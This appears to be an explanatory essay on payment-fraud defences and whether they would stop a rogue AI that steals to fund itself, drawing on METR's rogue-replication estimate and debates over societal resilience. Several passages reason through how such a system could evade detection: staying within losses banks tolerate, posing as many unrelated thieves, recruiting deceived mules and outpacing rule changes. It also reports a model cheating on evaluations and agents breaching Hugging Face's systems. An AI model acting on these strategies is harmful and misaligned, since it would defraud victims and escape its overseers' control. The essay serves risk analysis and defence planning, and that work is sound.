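# Defences against impersonation fraud and whether they would stop a rogue AI

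## How impersonation fraud works and where the defences stand

Impersonation fraud is theft in which the attacker poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, an executive, a supplier or a relative. It is older than computers, but it used to require a skilled mimic or forger. Cheap software can now clone voices and write fluent messages in most languages. Banks, regulators and companies have responded by changing how they check, delay and refund payments.

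A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation, would need to acquire money, computing power or accounts to keep running or expand, which is usually called resource acquisition. Fraud is often named as a source of the money because it requires neither a body nor legal employment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how much such a system might take from corporate email fraud alone. Whether today's payment defences would hinder such a system depends on what they check and at what point in a theft they check it.

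### The kinds of fraud

Official statistics sort payment fraud by who sends the money. In unauthorised fraud the attacker moves it without the account holder's consent, with stolen card details for instance, or by logging in to the victim's bank account. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam the attacker deceives the account holder into sending the payment personally. ("Push" because the payer sends the money out, as in a bank transfer, whereas a card payment lets the merchant pull it in.)

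The same impersonation can lead to fraud on either side of that line. In one scenario that Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, described to a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association, a caller claims to work in the bank's fraud department. If the caller persuades the customer to move savings to a "safe account", the loss is an APP scam. The loss is unauthorised fraud if the caller instead gets the customer to read out a one-time passcode (the short code a bank sends to a phone to confirm a login or purchase) and then uses it.

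Not every APP scam involves impersonation. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the yearly count by the British banking trade association, divides these scams into two groups. In "malicious redirection", the payer means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but the money goes to a criminal instead. In "malicious payee" fraud, the money reaches the intended recipient, who is a criminal, such as a seller who never ships the goods or someone selling a fund that does not exist. Scams in which criminals pose as banks, police, executives or suppliers fall under redirection. This split doesn't isolate impersonation perfectly, because UK Finance counts romance scams as malicious payee fraud even though they also rest on a false identity.

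Business email compromise (BEC) is impersonation fraud against companies. A fraudster tricks a company into paying by sending a message that seems to come from an executive or supplier, now often backed up by calls. American police statistics use the term more loosely and include private house buyers who receive a false email about their purchase.

### One payment in four stages

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on victims' complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes one of those house buyers. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase received an email, apparently from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million.

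The attacker first had to gain the buyer's trust, and a message that arrived at the right moment from the expected sender was enough. Banks see almost nothing of this stage because it happens on email, phone networks and social media. Based on victims' reports, UK Finance traces 66 per cent of British APP cases to online sources and another 17 per cent to telecoms. Other companies therefore run most of the defences, which include filtering spoofed calls, screening adverts and removing fake pages. Banks contribute public campaigns about what a real bank will never ask. In a survey of 14 large American banks that Benda cites, social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to take down content impersonating a bank, and did not respond to more than a fifth of requests.

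Next came approval, when the buyer ordered the wire and the bank sent it. Payment service providers (PSPs, meaning banks and other firms that send or receive payments for customers) have many of their defences at this stage. Some check the requester's identity, including passwords, one-time passcodes and voice authentication, in which software accepts a caller as the customer because the voice matches a stored sample. Others check the request itself. Confirmation of Payee, a British service, compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. In a callback, someone confirms the request by calling the supposed requester on a number already on file, not one supplied with the request. A call to the real title company would probably have stopped the Missouri fraud at this stage. Companies often want a second person to approve large sums. A PSP that suspects a payment can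 also place a payment hold on it, delaying it to allow time to investigate.

The thieves then had to move the money through mule accounts, which receive stolen money and pass it on, sometimes to another mule to make the trail harder to follow. The owner of a mule account may be an accomplice, but the owner in the Missouri case had also been deceived, through an overpayment scam. In this kind of scam, someone sends the victim money and asks them to send most of it elsewhere. The Missouri owner was told to forward $1 million to an account in Hong Kong. Banks look for accounts that behave like this, and UK Finance counted 12,438 disrupted mules in 2025.

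A victim who reports quickly can also get the money frozen. The FBI's Recovery Asset Team asks the receiving bank to freeze what is left in the account and, where it can, pursues the rest to the next account, or "second hop". This worked in Missouri, where the bank also found wires from other victims in the same account. In 2025 the team made 3,900 such attempts, covering $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and banks froze $679 million, or 58 per cent. That rate covers only thefts that somebody noticed and reported.

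Last, the thief converts the money into something nobody can recall, such as cryptocurrency, cash or gold, or moves it to a foreign bank, where it is hard to reach quickly. Defences are weaker at this stage. International requests to freeze money sometimes succeed, and 326 requests froze $172 million in 2025, but banks cannot freeze gold that a courier has already collected from the victim's house. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million.

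Refunds come after all four stages. The UK's reimbursement requirement, in force since October 2024, obliges PSPs to refund eligible victims of APP scams.

### Authentication, authorisation and deception

A bank can establish three different things about a payment, which discussions of "stopping fraud" often conflate. They are authentication (whether the person making the payment is the customer), authorisation (whether the customer wants to make it) and freedom from deception (whether the customer would still want to make it if they knew the truth).

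A payment can pass on authentication and authorisation and still be a theft. In August 2025, in another case from the FBI, some home buyers received an email that impersonated their attorneys and wired more than $449,000 from their bank. They really were the customers. They really did want to send that sum to that account. A perfect voice check would have let the payment through, and so would a clerk who asked whether they were sure, because the only false thing in the whole transaction was their belief about whose account it was. (They were lucky. The full amount was still sitting in the receiving account, on hold, when the bureau's request arrived.)

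Deception is hard to test for because the bank usually relies on the customer for information, and the customer has been deceived. Asking again may not help. Benda told senators that bank staff sometimes meet customers whom a scammer has coached to lie about the purpose of a payment, or to distrust the employee trying to protect them. A useful test therefore has to draw on information the attacker has not influenced, such as a callback to the real supplier or the history of the receiving account.

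In April 2025, for example, a city government in Oregon fell for a BEC email and wired more than $6 million to the Missouri mule account, a month after the first freeze on that account. The city's order would have looked valid, but the earlier freeze, which involved a different victim, gave the receiving bank a reason to doubt it. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the wire.

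A thief can pass a bank's authentication check if the victim reads out a one-time passcode. UK Finance describes this as a prevalent way of compromising cards. It also credits such checks with reducing the average loss, which for remote purchases with stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. So a defence that attackers regularly get round can still limit what they take, at least while each theft takes some effort.

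| Defence | Where it acts | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| One-time passcode, voice authentication | Approval | Authentication |
| Second approver in a company | Approval | Authorisation; deception only if the approver checks independently |
| Confirmation of Payee | Approval | Deception, where the account name does not match |
| Callback | Approval | Deception about who made the request |
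| Payment hold | Approval | Nothing alone; it leaves time for other checks |
| Monitoring of mule accounts | Receiving accounts | Deception, from the account's history |
| Freeze or recall | Receiving accounts, occasionally later | Nothing new; it follows a report or a suspicion |
| Reimbursement requirement | After the theft | Nothing about the payment; it moves the loss |

### How much money is involved

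UK Finance puts British fraud losses for 2025 at £1,279.8 million. Unauthorised fraud made up £703.4 million of this, across 3.8 million cases, and authorised push payment (APP) scams made up £576.4 million, across 248,070 cases. The average loss was around £2,300 for an APP case and less than £200 for an unauthorised one. The totals include money that banks later recovered.

Unauthorised losses fell 5 per cent on the year, while APP losses rose 19 per cent. Fake investments and fake sellers drove the increase. Cloned voices probably don't explain it, because losses to redirection scams, which include most impersonation, fell. Those losses came to roughly £139 million, just under a quarter of the APP total, down from more than half in 2020. Invoice fraud and both kinds of impersonation scam that UK Finance tracks (bank or police, and other) fell to their lowest level since 2020, the first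 year with comparable data. UK Finance attributes the fall in impersonation to banks' spending on prevention and to customer education. As a banking trade body, it has an interest in crediting the banks, but the explanation is plausible, since a name check can expose a redirected payment but does little when the victim intends to pay the fraudster.

Whether the APP total is rising or falling depends partly on how scams are dated. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, counts it when it happened. It finds that scams over the country's main instant-payment system fell after October 2024. The two counts need not conflict, because victims of investment scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, so some of the losses in UK Finance's 2025 total belong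 to earlier years.

In the United States, the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise (BEC) in 2025. Reported losses were $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, up from a total of $2.77 billion the year before. Only investment fraud had higher total losses. The FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type, so it counts other kinds of impersonation separately, including government impersonation ($798 million) and technical or customer support fraud ($2.1 billion). These figures include only losses that victims reported, so the true losses are probably higher.

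It is uncertain how many of these frauds used AI. The FBI applies its "AI related" label to complaints that mention AI, and many victims would not know if AI had been used.

### The human-paced attacker

Most of this fraud still takes a lot of human labour. People have to keep up the conversations and find new mules when banks close the old mules' accounts. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the operations.

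An attacker is human-paced if the time of the people involved limits how many victims it can work on at once and how fast it adapts when a defence changes. Payment defences developed in response to such attackers. A callback that takes a company five minutes may waste a week of a fraudster's preparation, and freezing a mule account forces the fraudster to recruit another mule.

The limit is already weaker at some of the four stages than at others. The FBI says a single account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to different recipients at several banks simultaneously, so some attackers already move money faster than any clerk could review it. The limit is also loosening at the stage of gaining trust. Benda told senators that generative AI lets one criminal organisation maintain many false relationships at once, produce messages around the clock and adjust them to what each victim says.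 A joint industry report he cites also lists AI agents as "attack surrogates" that can automate account takeover and other fraud.

Those agents still work for someone. A rogue AI would not be limited by staff hours, but it would have to hire or deceive an accomplice to open an account in a real name or collect gold from a doorstep. The owner of the Missouri mule account had been ready to receive stolen wires on a scammer's instructions, which suggests that deceiving an accomplice is not especially hard.

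## The case that institutions are hardening against AI

Banks introduced most of their payment defences because criminals were robbing their customers, and nobody had a rogue AI in mind. On the hardening view of AI risk, societies tend to become safer from a dangerous technology by suffering many small losses and changing their procedures in response. The procedures banks adopted because of ordinary thieves would then also obstruct an AI system that tried to steal. The researchers whose arguments support this view write about AI in general and mention payments only in passing, so applying it to fraud extends what they say.

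### Adapting society instead of the model

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to reduce harm from AI. Developers and governments can change what AI systems can do or who can get them, for instance by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also change the rest of society so that the available systems do less damage, which the researchers call adaptation. They compare it to climate policy, where countries cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

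They would not rely on the models alone because capable models keep getting cheaper to train. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to train such models, some will release them without safeguards, and others will remove the safeguards from existing models or steal the models. A callback works the same way whichever model the attacker has.

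Jamie Bernardi, one of the paper's lead authors, gives a historical precedent in a blog post, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars did not get slower. Engineers added seatbelts and airbags, governments enforced speed limits, and drink-driving became less acceptable.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, and someone uses it in a way that could do damage. If that use succeeds, it causes an initial harm, which leads to a wider impact. Avoidance interventions make the harmful use less likely to happen, defence interventions make it less likely to succeed, and remedial interventions limit the consequences if it succeeds.

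The paper illustrates this with spear phishing, in which an attacker sends fraudulent messages tailored to a particular recipient. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write such messages to a company's staff and steal sensitive information. To avoid the attack, the company can make staff names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company can train staff to recognise the messages and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive material. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so that the thief cannot trust what was stolen.

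Bernardi's blog post also uses financial scams as an example, dividing the responses into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance means visibly enforcing laws against scams and getting better at detecting misuse. Defence includes spam filters and public awareness. Remedy means insurance or compensation for people who lose money.

To sort payment defences this way, one first has to decide what counts as the initial harm. Bernardi and colleagues suggest picking one harm and arranging the other steps around it. If the initial harm is money leaving the victim's account, the defences fall into these groups:

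| Class | Effect on a fraud | Payment defences |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Makes the attempt harder or riskier | Prosecution; removal of fake pages and adverts; closing mule accounts |
| Defence | Stops an attempt from moving money | Voice authentication; one-time passcodes; callback; second approver; Confirmation of Payee; payment hold; public warnings |
| Remedy | Limits the loss after money has moved | Freeze or recall; reimbursement requirement |

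Some of the defences in the table would not hinder a rogue AI. A defence can prevent fraud by threatening punishment or by denying the attacker something it needs. The threat of prison may deter a human accomplice, but a court cannot jail an AI system. Closing a mule account stops any attacker from using it, including one that does not fear punishment.

Remedies also differ in whether they take money from the thief. Bernardi and colleagues are concerned with the damage to society, but resource acquisition depends on how much the thief keeps. A freeze reduces that amount, while a refund compensates the victim but leaves the thief with the money. The reimbursement requirement could therefore hinder a rogue AI only indirectly, by making PSPs pay for scams, which would give them a reason to improve the other defences.

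Bernardi and colleagues discuss loss of control over AI, but their example is of institutions gradually handing important decisions to AI systems, which involves no theft. They acknowledge in a footnote that some harmful systems may have no human user, so a rogue AI fits their framework. They make no claim about whether the interventions they list would work. The framework helps to organise the defences, but evidence that they work has to come from elsewhere.

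### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues think societies adapt by repeating three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Implement the appropriate responses and measure how well they work.

The measurements show what risk remains, and the cycle starts again. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

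British policy on APP scams closely follows this pattern. UK Finance measures the problem each year, the reimbursement requirement responds to it, and the Frontier Economics evaluation checks the result.

Fraud also avoids a difficulty that Bernardi and colleagues expect with other AI risks, that AI's part in a harm is often indirect and hard to trace. A bank can see that customers are losing money to a certain kind of transfer and act on it without learning whether software wrote the messages.

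But the cycle can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. They worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can respond, and they are especially concerned about irreversible damage. Ordinary fraud rarely does irreversible damage to the banking system, which survives each theft and can learn from it. But a rogue AI might need to succeed only once, if a single large theft paid for enough computing power somewhere out of reach, and institutions would then learn too late to stop it.

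### Resilience as the main protection

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse of AI have to lie outside the model.

Their example is also phishing. An attacker scans social media for personal details, picks targets, has a model write a persuasive email to each, and then uses the passwords they send back. The model cannot distinguish this request from one for a marketing email, because only the attacker knows how the steps fit together. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. These defences developed over decades against human attackers. They need strengthening against AI-enabled attacks, but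 "the fundamental approach remains valid".

They then extend the argument from misuse to misalignment, where an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. "In our view, the primary defense against misalignment, again, lies downstream," they write, and list financial controls among the institutional safeguards that provide "multiple layers of protection".

This passage is the closest Narayanan and Kapoor come to saying that payment defences would stop a rogue AI, but it concerns AI systems that organisations use under human oversight. The financial controls it describes restrain something like an employee, whereas a rogue AI committing fraud would attack from outside, unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor also regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent, so readers who expect AI systems far more capable than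 any human criminal will find their argument less reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted much of what they had said about jobs but thought the dangers of AI might justify restricting what companies can release. They answer that such restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions gain a few months, and a breakthrough that made training cheaper could eliminate even that delay. Resilience, they argue, spreads defences across society, where they help whatever the source of the attack.

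Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools. The reply also corrects the common misreading that they expect the same delay for attackers, who can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Their confidence about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on whether people invest in defence. They concede that the transition will not be smooth by default, that hospitals, schools and small government agencies are under-defended, and that the US government has a poor record on this kind of work.

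### The argument applied to payments

For payments, the hardening view comes down to four premises:

1. Fraud causes losses that are frequent, visible and survivable.
2. Those losses put pressure on banks, companies and regulators to act.
3. Many of the resulting controls check the payment and not the attacker, so they apply to any attacker.
4. Defenders can use AI too.

If all of these are true, a rogue AI that turned to fraud would face a payment system that human criminals had already forced to improve.

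The argument depends mostly on the claim that controls check the payment rather than the attacker. Without that claim, it shows only that institutions learn to stop human criminals, which nobody disputes. Suppose someone who sounds like a supplier's finance director phones a company and asks it to pay the next invoice into a new account. If the clerk listens for anything odd in the voice, they are checking the attacker, and a good enough voice clone will fool them. If the clerk instead hangs up and calls the number on file, the real finance director answers and knows nothing about a new account. This check doesn't rely on the voice, so it works equally well whether the first caller was a teenager, a criminal gang or an AI system capable of flawless imitation.

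But a control that applies to every attacker may not protect equally well against all of them. If a control stops 99 attempts in 100, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts gets one through, and an attacker who makes a million gets ten thousand through. Some controls also don't check the payment itself. Voice authentication, for example, checks only the speaker.

The claim about frequent losses is true of large banks but less so of a single company, which may never have dealt with a BEC attempt before the one that costs it six figures. Whether losses create pressure also depends on who bears them, since a bank that can leave the loss with its customer has less reason to act than one that must refund it.

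Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent for defenders' use of AI comes from software security. Programs that search automatically for flaws in software have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less secure, and that teenagers could take down major websites.

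Banks have a comparable advantage, since they can see years of account history that a fraudster cannot. The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to customers, because a software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to everyone, but no such repair exists for a customer's willingness to believe a caller.

Defensive AI has already been used against an autonomous attacker in one case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*, by the consultancy Chertoff Group, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and repaired the damage largely with its own AI. This is encouraging, but the agents did get in, and the incident did not test payment checks because no payment was involved.

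Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for hardening society's defences even against a hostile superintelligence. In response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI systems take over, he called for society to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down every wolf. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that this approach is sometimes impractical. He gave the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't make everyone impossible to kill.

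Payments are easier to protect than human bodies, since nearly every transfer already passes through a payment service provider that can check it. Kokotajlo's other objection is harder to answer. If all the most capable AI systems were misaligned, defenders would be relying on them to build defences, and they could quietly neglect whichever ones would stop them. This objection undermines the premise that defenders can use AI too, but it applies less to callbacks, which need only a telephone and someone willing to use it.

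### What the view predicts

If the hardening view is right, losses should fall where the institution that can prevent a fraud also has to pay for it. The fall in British scams after the reimbursement requirement came into force fits this. American losses from business email compromise fit less well, because the defrauded company usually bears the loss and so has a strong reason to prevent it, yet reported losses rose by about 10 per cent in 2025. Defenders could answer that attempts may have risen faster than losses, or that most companies meet this fraud too rarely to learn from it. Both are possible, but the FBI's totals cannot confirm either because they count complaints, not attempts.

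Even if fraud losses fell, that would be weak evidence that the defences would stop a rogue AI. Losses would also fall if the defences worked only because today's attackers are short of time and staff.

If this view is right, institutions will also abandon a broken check before thieves have made large sums from it. Voice authentication is the obvious test, because it relies on the sound of a person's voice, which is cheap to clone. Some banks have begun to retire it, but that supports the view only if they acted on warnings rather than waiting for losses.

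The hardening view's most informative prediction is that controls which check the payment will keep working even when imitation is perfect. Where companies actually call back on a number already on file, better voice clones should not bring thieves more money. It would count heavily against the view if staff repeatedly made the call properly, reached what they took to be the real supplier and still paid a thief. Cases where staff skipped the call would show only that people don't always follow the rules, though a rogue AI could profit from that as easily as anyone else.

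## The case that the defences hold only against human-paced attackers

If payment controls work only because thieves are short of time and staff, an attacker without those limits could get through defences that look adequate today. The argument starts from METR's work on AI systems that earn enough to cover their own running costs.

### METR's estimate

In November 2024 METR published an analysis of what it calls rogue replication, in which AI systems obtain the resources they need to run independently of humans, hold on to them and evade shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to such systems multiplying, and estimated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for business email compromise (BEC).

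*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* had raised the same worry in 2023. It divided the ability into four parts: making money, "for example through freelance work or cybercrime", spending it on computing power, installing copies on new machines, and noticing when a strategy fails and trying another. METR's later estimate quantified the first part.

The reasoning is short:

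1. Take the amount that BEC thieves steal in a year.
2. Assume that rogue AI systems get 5 per cent of it.
3. Treat that sum as income, which buys computing power to run more copies.

The FBI's figure for 2025 is about $3.05 billion, and 5 per cent of that is roughly $152 million. For the same share to bring in $200 million, the market would have to be at least $4 billion, which is plausible because many thefts go unreported.

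The 5 per cent share is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. A 1 per cent share would bring in about $30 million. The FBI attributed slightly more than that in 2025 BEC losses to AI-generated emails and voice cloning, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That count probably misses many cases, but a rogue AI with 5 per cent of the market would be taking about five times as much as all the BEC thieves the FBI identified as using AI.

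Nor is everything a victim loses income for the attacker. Banks freeze some of the money, and accomplices expect to be paid.

The estimate also assumes today's controls and today's criminals, which the hardening view disputes. If companies learn to call suppliers back before changing their bank details, the market shrinks before any rogue AI arrives. If human criminals adopt the same AI tools first, a rogue AI would face more competition and better-prepared victims. But 5 per cent is not an upper limit either, because a new attacker could enlarge the market by defrauding companies that no criminal had found worth the trouble.

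### What METR has said since

In its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged rogue replication very unlikely for agents developed over the following six months, provided progress stayed on trend. METR based this partly on the "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. It projected that this would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for rogue replication. It also noted that agents which could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. An agent would have to be far more reliable to hide from police and fraud-prevention teams.

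Those six months have now passed. In June, METR (2026) evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the model's frequent cheating on the tests. METR considered none of these estimates reliable, but still thought that limited capability did more than good alignment to keep the risk of catastrophic loss of control down.

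AI agents seem to be worse at the skills fraud requires than at programming. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) said that agents could recreate complex programs that would take a human weeks, but did significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries. A thief needs all three to keep a finance department convinced without attracting a bank's attention. This is a reason to doubt that current systems could take 5 per cent of the BEC market, but it is little evidence of whether the defences would hold against a system without those weaknesses.

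METR now gives rogue replication lower priority than dangers inside AI companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* covers three subjects: the alignment of developers' internal systems, whether those systems could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. It does not cover replication in the outside world, probably because a system hiding inside a developer would already have computers to run on and would not need to steal money for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that agents at four large developers could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected that agents would be able to make such deployments substantially more robust within months.

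The case against the defences therefore can't rest on METR's estimate alone. Its supporters give three reasons to think that removing the limits of human labour would make a large difference: an AI system can run many tailored deceptions at once, change tactics faster than institutions change rules, and fund itself from the losses that institutions already tolerate.

### Scale without a loss of quality

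Fraudsters used to have to choose between a few convincing attempts and many crude ones. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early forecast of how attackers would use the technology, attributed this trade-off to the skilled labour that convincing attempts take. In the most effective spear phishing, someone has to pick valuable targets, research their social and professional networks, and write messages that are plausible in that setting. The forecast said that if software did part of this work, more people could attempt spear phishing, and attackers could become less selective about their victims.

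Less choosy attackers would be a particular problem for small companies. A supplier with 20 employees may never have been worth a week of a skilled fraudster's time, and so may never have needed a callback rule.

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) reports that spear-phishing software once took considerable technical skill to build and was only slightly better than older methods. By 2026 the task had become much easier. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a system that uses a target's social media activity, including relationships and recent events, to write a personalised email.

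*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates when AI phishing becomes profitable. Building the tool is expensive, so an attacker has to spread the cost over enough targets. With around 5,000 targets, about as many people as work at a medium-sized enterprise, AI phishing did better financially than human experts under all the assumptions tested, though that could still mean only that it lost less money. To break even, an attacker needed 2,859 targets under the most favourable assumptions and 54,123 under the least favourable.

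A rogue AI would not pay wages, but it would have other costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which examines how an AI system might support itself, says the system's revenue would have to cover running the model, storage and transaction fees. Honest work may not earn enough to cover these costs. In one case the paper cites, an AI agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The average BEC complaint to the FBI involves a loss of about $123,000, so one successful fraud could pay for a great many failed attempts.

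All this evidence concerns gaining the victim's trust, where AI does seem to have removed the trade-off between scale and quality. Even there, *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists some remaining limits, including the realism of the persona, delays in communication, and access to the infrastructure for delivering messages and calls. AI has less effect on the later stages of a theft. An attacker can send a thousand convincing emails in the time it once took to write one, but each theft still requires an account to receive the money.

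### Changing tactics faster than the rules change

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* also reports that fraud agents can remember earlier exchanges and adjust their tactics during a conversation. A good human con artist does that too. The larger difference is how quickly a better script can spread. A gang has to teach it to its staff, while copies of an AI system could all switch to it at once.

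The copies might improve even if none of them understood why a tactic worked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a form of natural selection in which copies that earn more, or evade detection better, replace the others. If a bank began to question transfers above a certain size, the copies that happened to ask for less would earn more and multiply.

An attacker that adapts within hours has a large advantage over defences that change slowly. A new legal duty goes through consultation and gives firms time to comply, and a company may not revise its payment policy until something goes wrong. The advantage is smaller against a bank's fraud detection, because the bank can change the settings much sooner.

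Trial and error also has drawbacks for the attacker. A bank that blocks a payment doesn't have to explain why, so the attacker may not know what to change. Meanwhile, the bank learns from the attempt. The payments writer Patrick McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, observes that checks requiring a phone number or a conversation tend to reveal information about a fraud operation that defenders can use. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI scam agents learn more from failed attempts than banks do.

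### Living within the tolerated loss

McKenzie's main argument is that businesses should not try to eliminate fraud. He is writing about purchases made with stolen cards and similar credentials, which he says cost the world $10 billion to $20 billion a year. Merchants pay for most of this fraud and could prevent nearly all of it. For example, they could insist on shaking every customer's hand, but that would shut out honest customers who live too far away as well as foreign gangs. Past some point, stricter checks lose more in honest sales than they save in fraud. A streaming service loses little when someone steals a subscription, so it tolerates more fraud than a shop selling expensive hardware.

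McKenzie's merchant bears the losses from fraud and also profits from easier sales, so it has reason to get the balance right. A bank that speeds up transfers may instead be risking its customers' money. McKenzie sees a role for regulation where firms can "spend other people's risk budgets". But regulators can't remove the trade-off, because a bank that stopped every suspicious transfer would also stop many honest ones.

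On this argument, a rogue AI could fund itself with thefts that the controls are set to allow, so it would not need to defeat them. Criminals might do the same, but gang members want to get rich, whereas an AI system could steal only enough to cover its running costs.

The problem with this plan is its size, because an attacker that took a noticeable share of all losses would create a pattern, and banks are good at finding patterns. At the FBI's average loss, taking 5 per cent of the BEC market would require about 1,240 successful frauds a year, or more than three a day. Each would send money to an account that a bank can examine, and one report can expose the others, as the freeze on the Missouri mule account did. Uri Rivner (2026), who runs a company that sells banks software for resolving fraud alerts, recommends rules that combine signals, such as a new recipient, a large amount and a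 new device, and factor in how quickly events follow one another.

The attacker could try to look like many unrelated thieves. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses this problem in markets where AI agents sell services. If identities are easy to get, one owner can operate several agents at once. Bank accounts are harder to get, because an AI system has no legal identity of its own, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes. Reusing an account would link the thefts it was used for, so the attacker would constantly have to recruit new money mules to avoid this.

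Finding the pattern might not be enough to stop the thefts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that North Korea has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a rogue AI could copy its methods. The thefts have continued even though investigators know who is responsible. The comparison is imperfect, since North Korea has a territory where foreign police cannot make arrests, and breaking into a cryptocurrency exchange avoids the checks that a bank applies to a transfer.

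The reply about patterns is strong against an attacker of the size METR imagined but weak against a small one. A rogue AI that stole $1 million a year would account for about eight average cases among nearly 25,000 BEC complaints, and banks would be unlikely to connect them. Losses small enough to be tolerated could therefore keep a rogue AI with modest computing bills running, but not pay for rapid growth.

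### What the view predicts

If the defences work because human attackers can only do so much, controls that depend on staff time should fail when the number of attempts rises sharply. Rivner writes that an attack on 500 customers at once would mean an unpleasant day for one of the world's largest banks but a crisis for a small one, where alerts would pile up faster than analysts could clear them. He says that criminals already target hundreds of American banks and credit unions every week, and choose small ones because they are easier to overwhelm. He has a product to sell and gives no loss figures, so his account is better evidence of how such an attack would work than of how often it succeeds.

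Callbacks should be harder to overwhelm, at least when the attempts are spread over many companies. Ten thousand fake invoices sent to ten thousand companies would give each clerk one extra call. Sending them all to one company would swamp its staff but also make the attack obvious. The same conflict weakens the wider argument about speed, because an attacker cannot both flood a bank with alerts and stay hidden within the losses the bank tolerates.

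If this view is right, losses should also shift faster than new rules can be made. After a new rule, fraud should fall on the payments it covers and soon reappear on those it doesn't. In Britain, redirection scams have fallen while investment losses have risen, which looks like such a shift, although some of the investment thefts may predate the rules thought to have caused it.

The hardest prediction to test is that the defences' success against criminals will not carry over to a rogue AI. The nearest test is a criminal group that leaves almost all the work to AI agents. If callbacks and account monitoring stopped such a group as often as they stop gangs with human callers, the case for dismissing the defences would be much weaker. But if the group made many more attempts and its success rate did not fall, that would suggest the defences' good record owed more to the cost of employing people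 than to the defences themselves.

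## Voice authentication and its retirement

The history of voice authentication suggests that institutions don't necessarily drop a check once AI has broken it. In 2023 reporters got past voice checks with cheap clones of their own voices. Two years later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve audience that AI had defeated voice authentication. Hardly any institution has publicly retired it, and several have introduced it since.

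### How software recognises a voice

Engineers call the technique speaker verification. It starts with enrolment, in which the institution identifies the customer some other way and records a sample of speech. Fortune's *Meet your new password* (2013) describes the process at Barclays, an early adopter. Customers repeated a phrase on one call, and on a second call the bank checked that the software recognised them. Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* needs at least three strong recordings of the phrase "My voice is my password". Fidelity, the American broker, takes its sample from a short conversation with a representative, with no set phrase.

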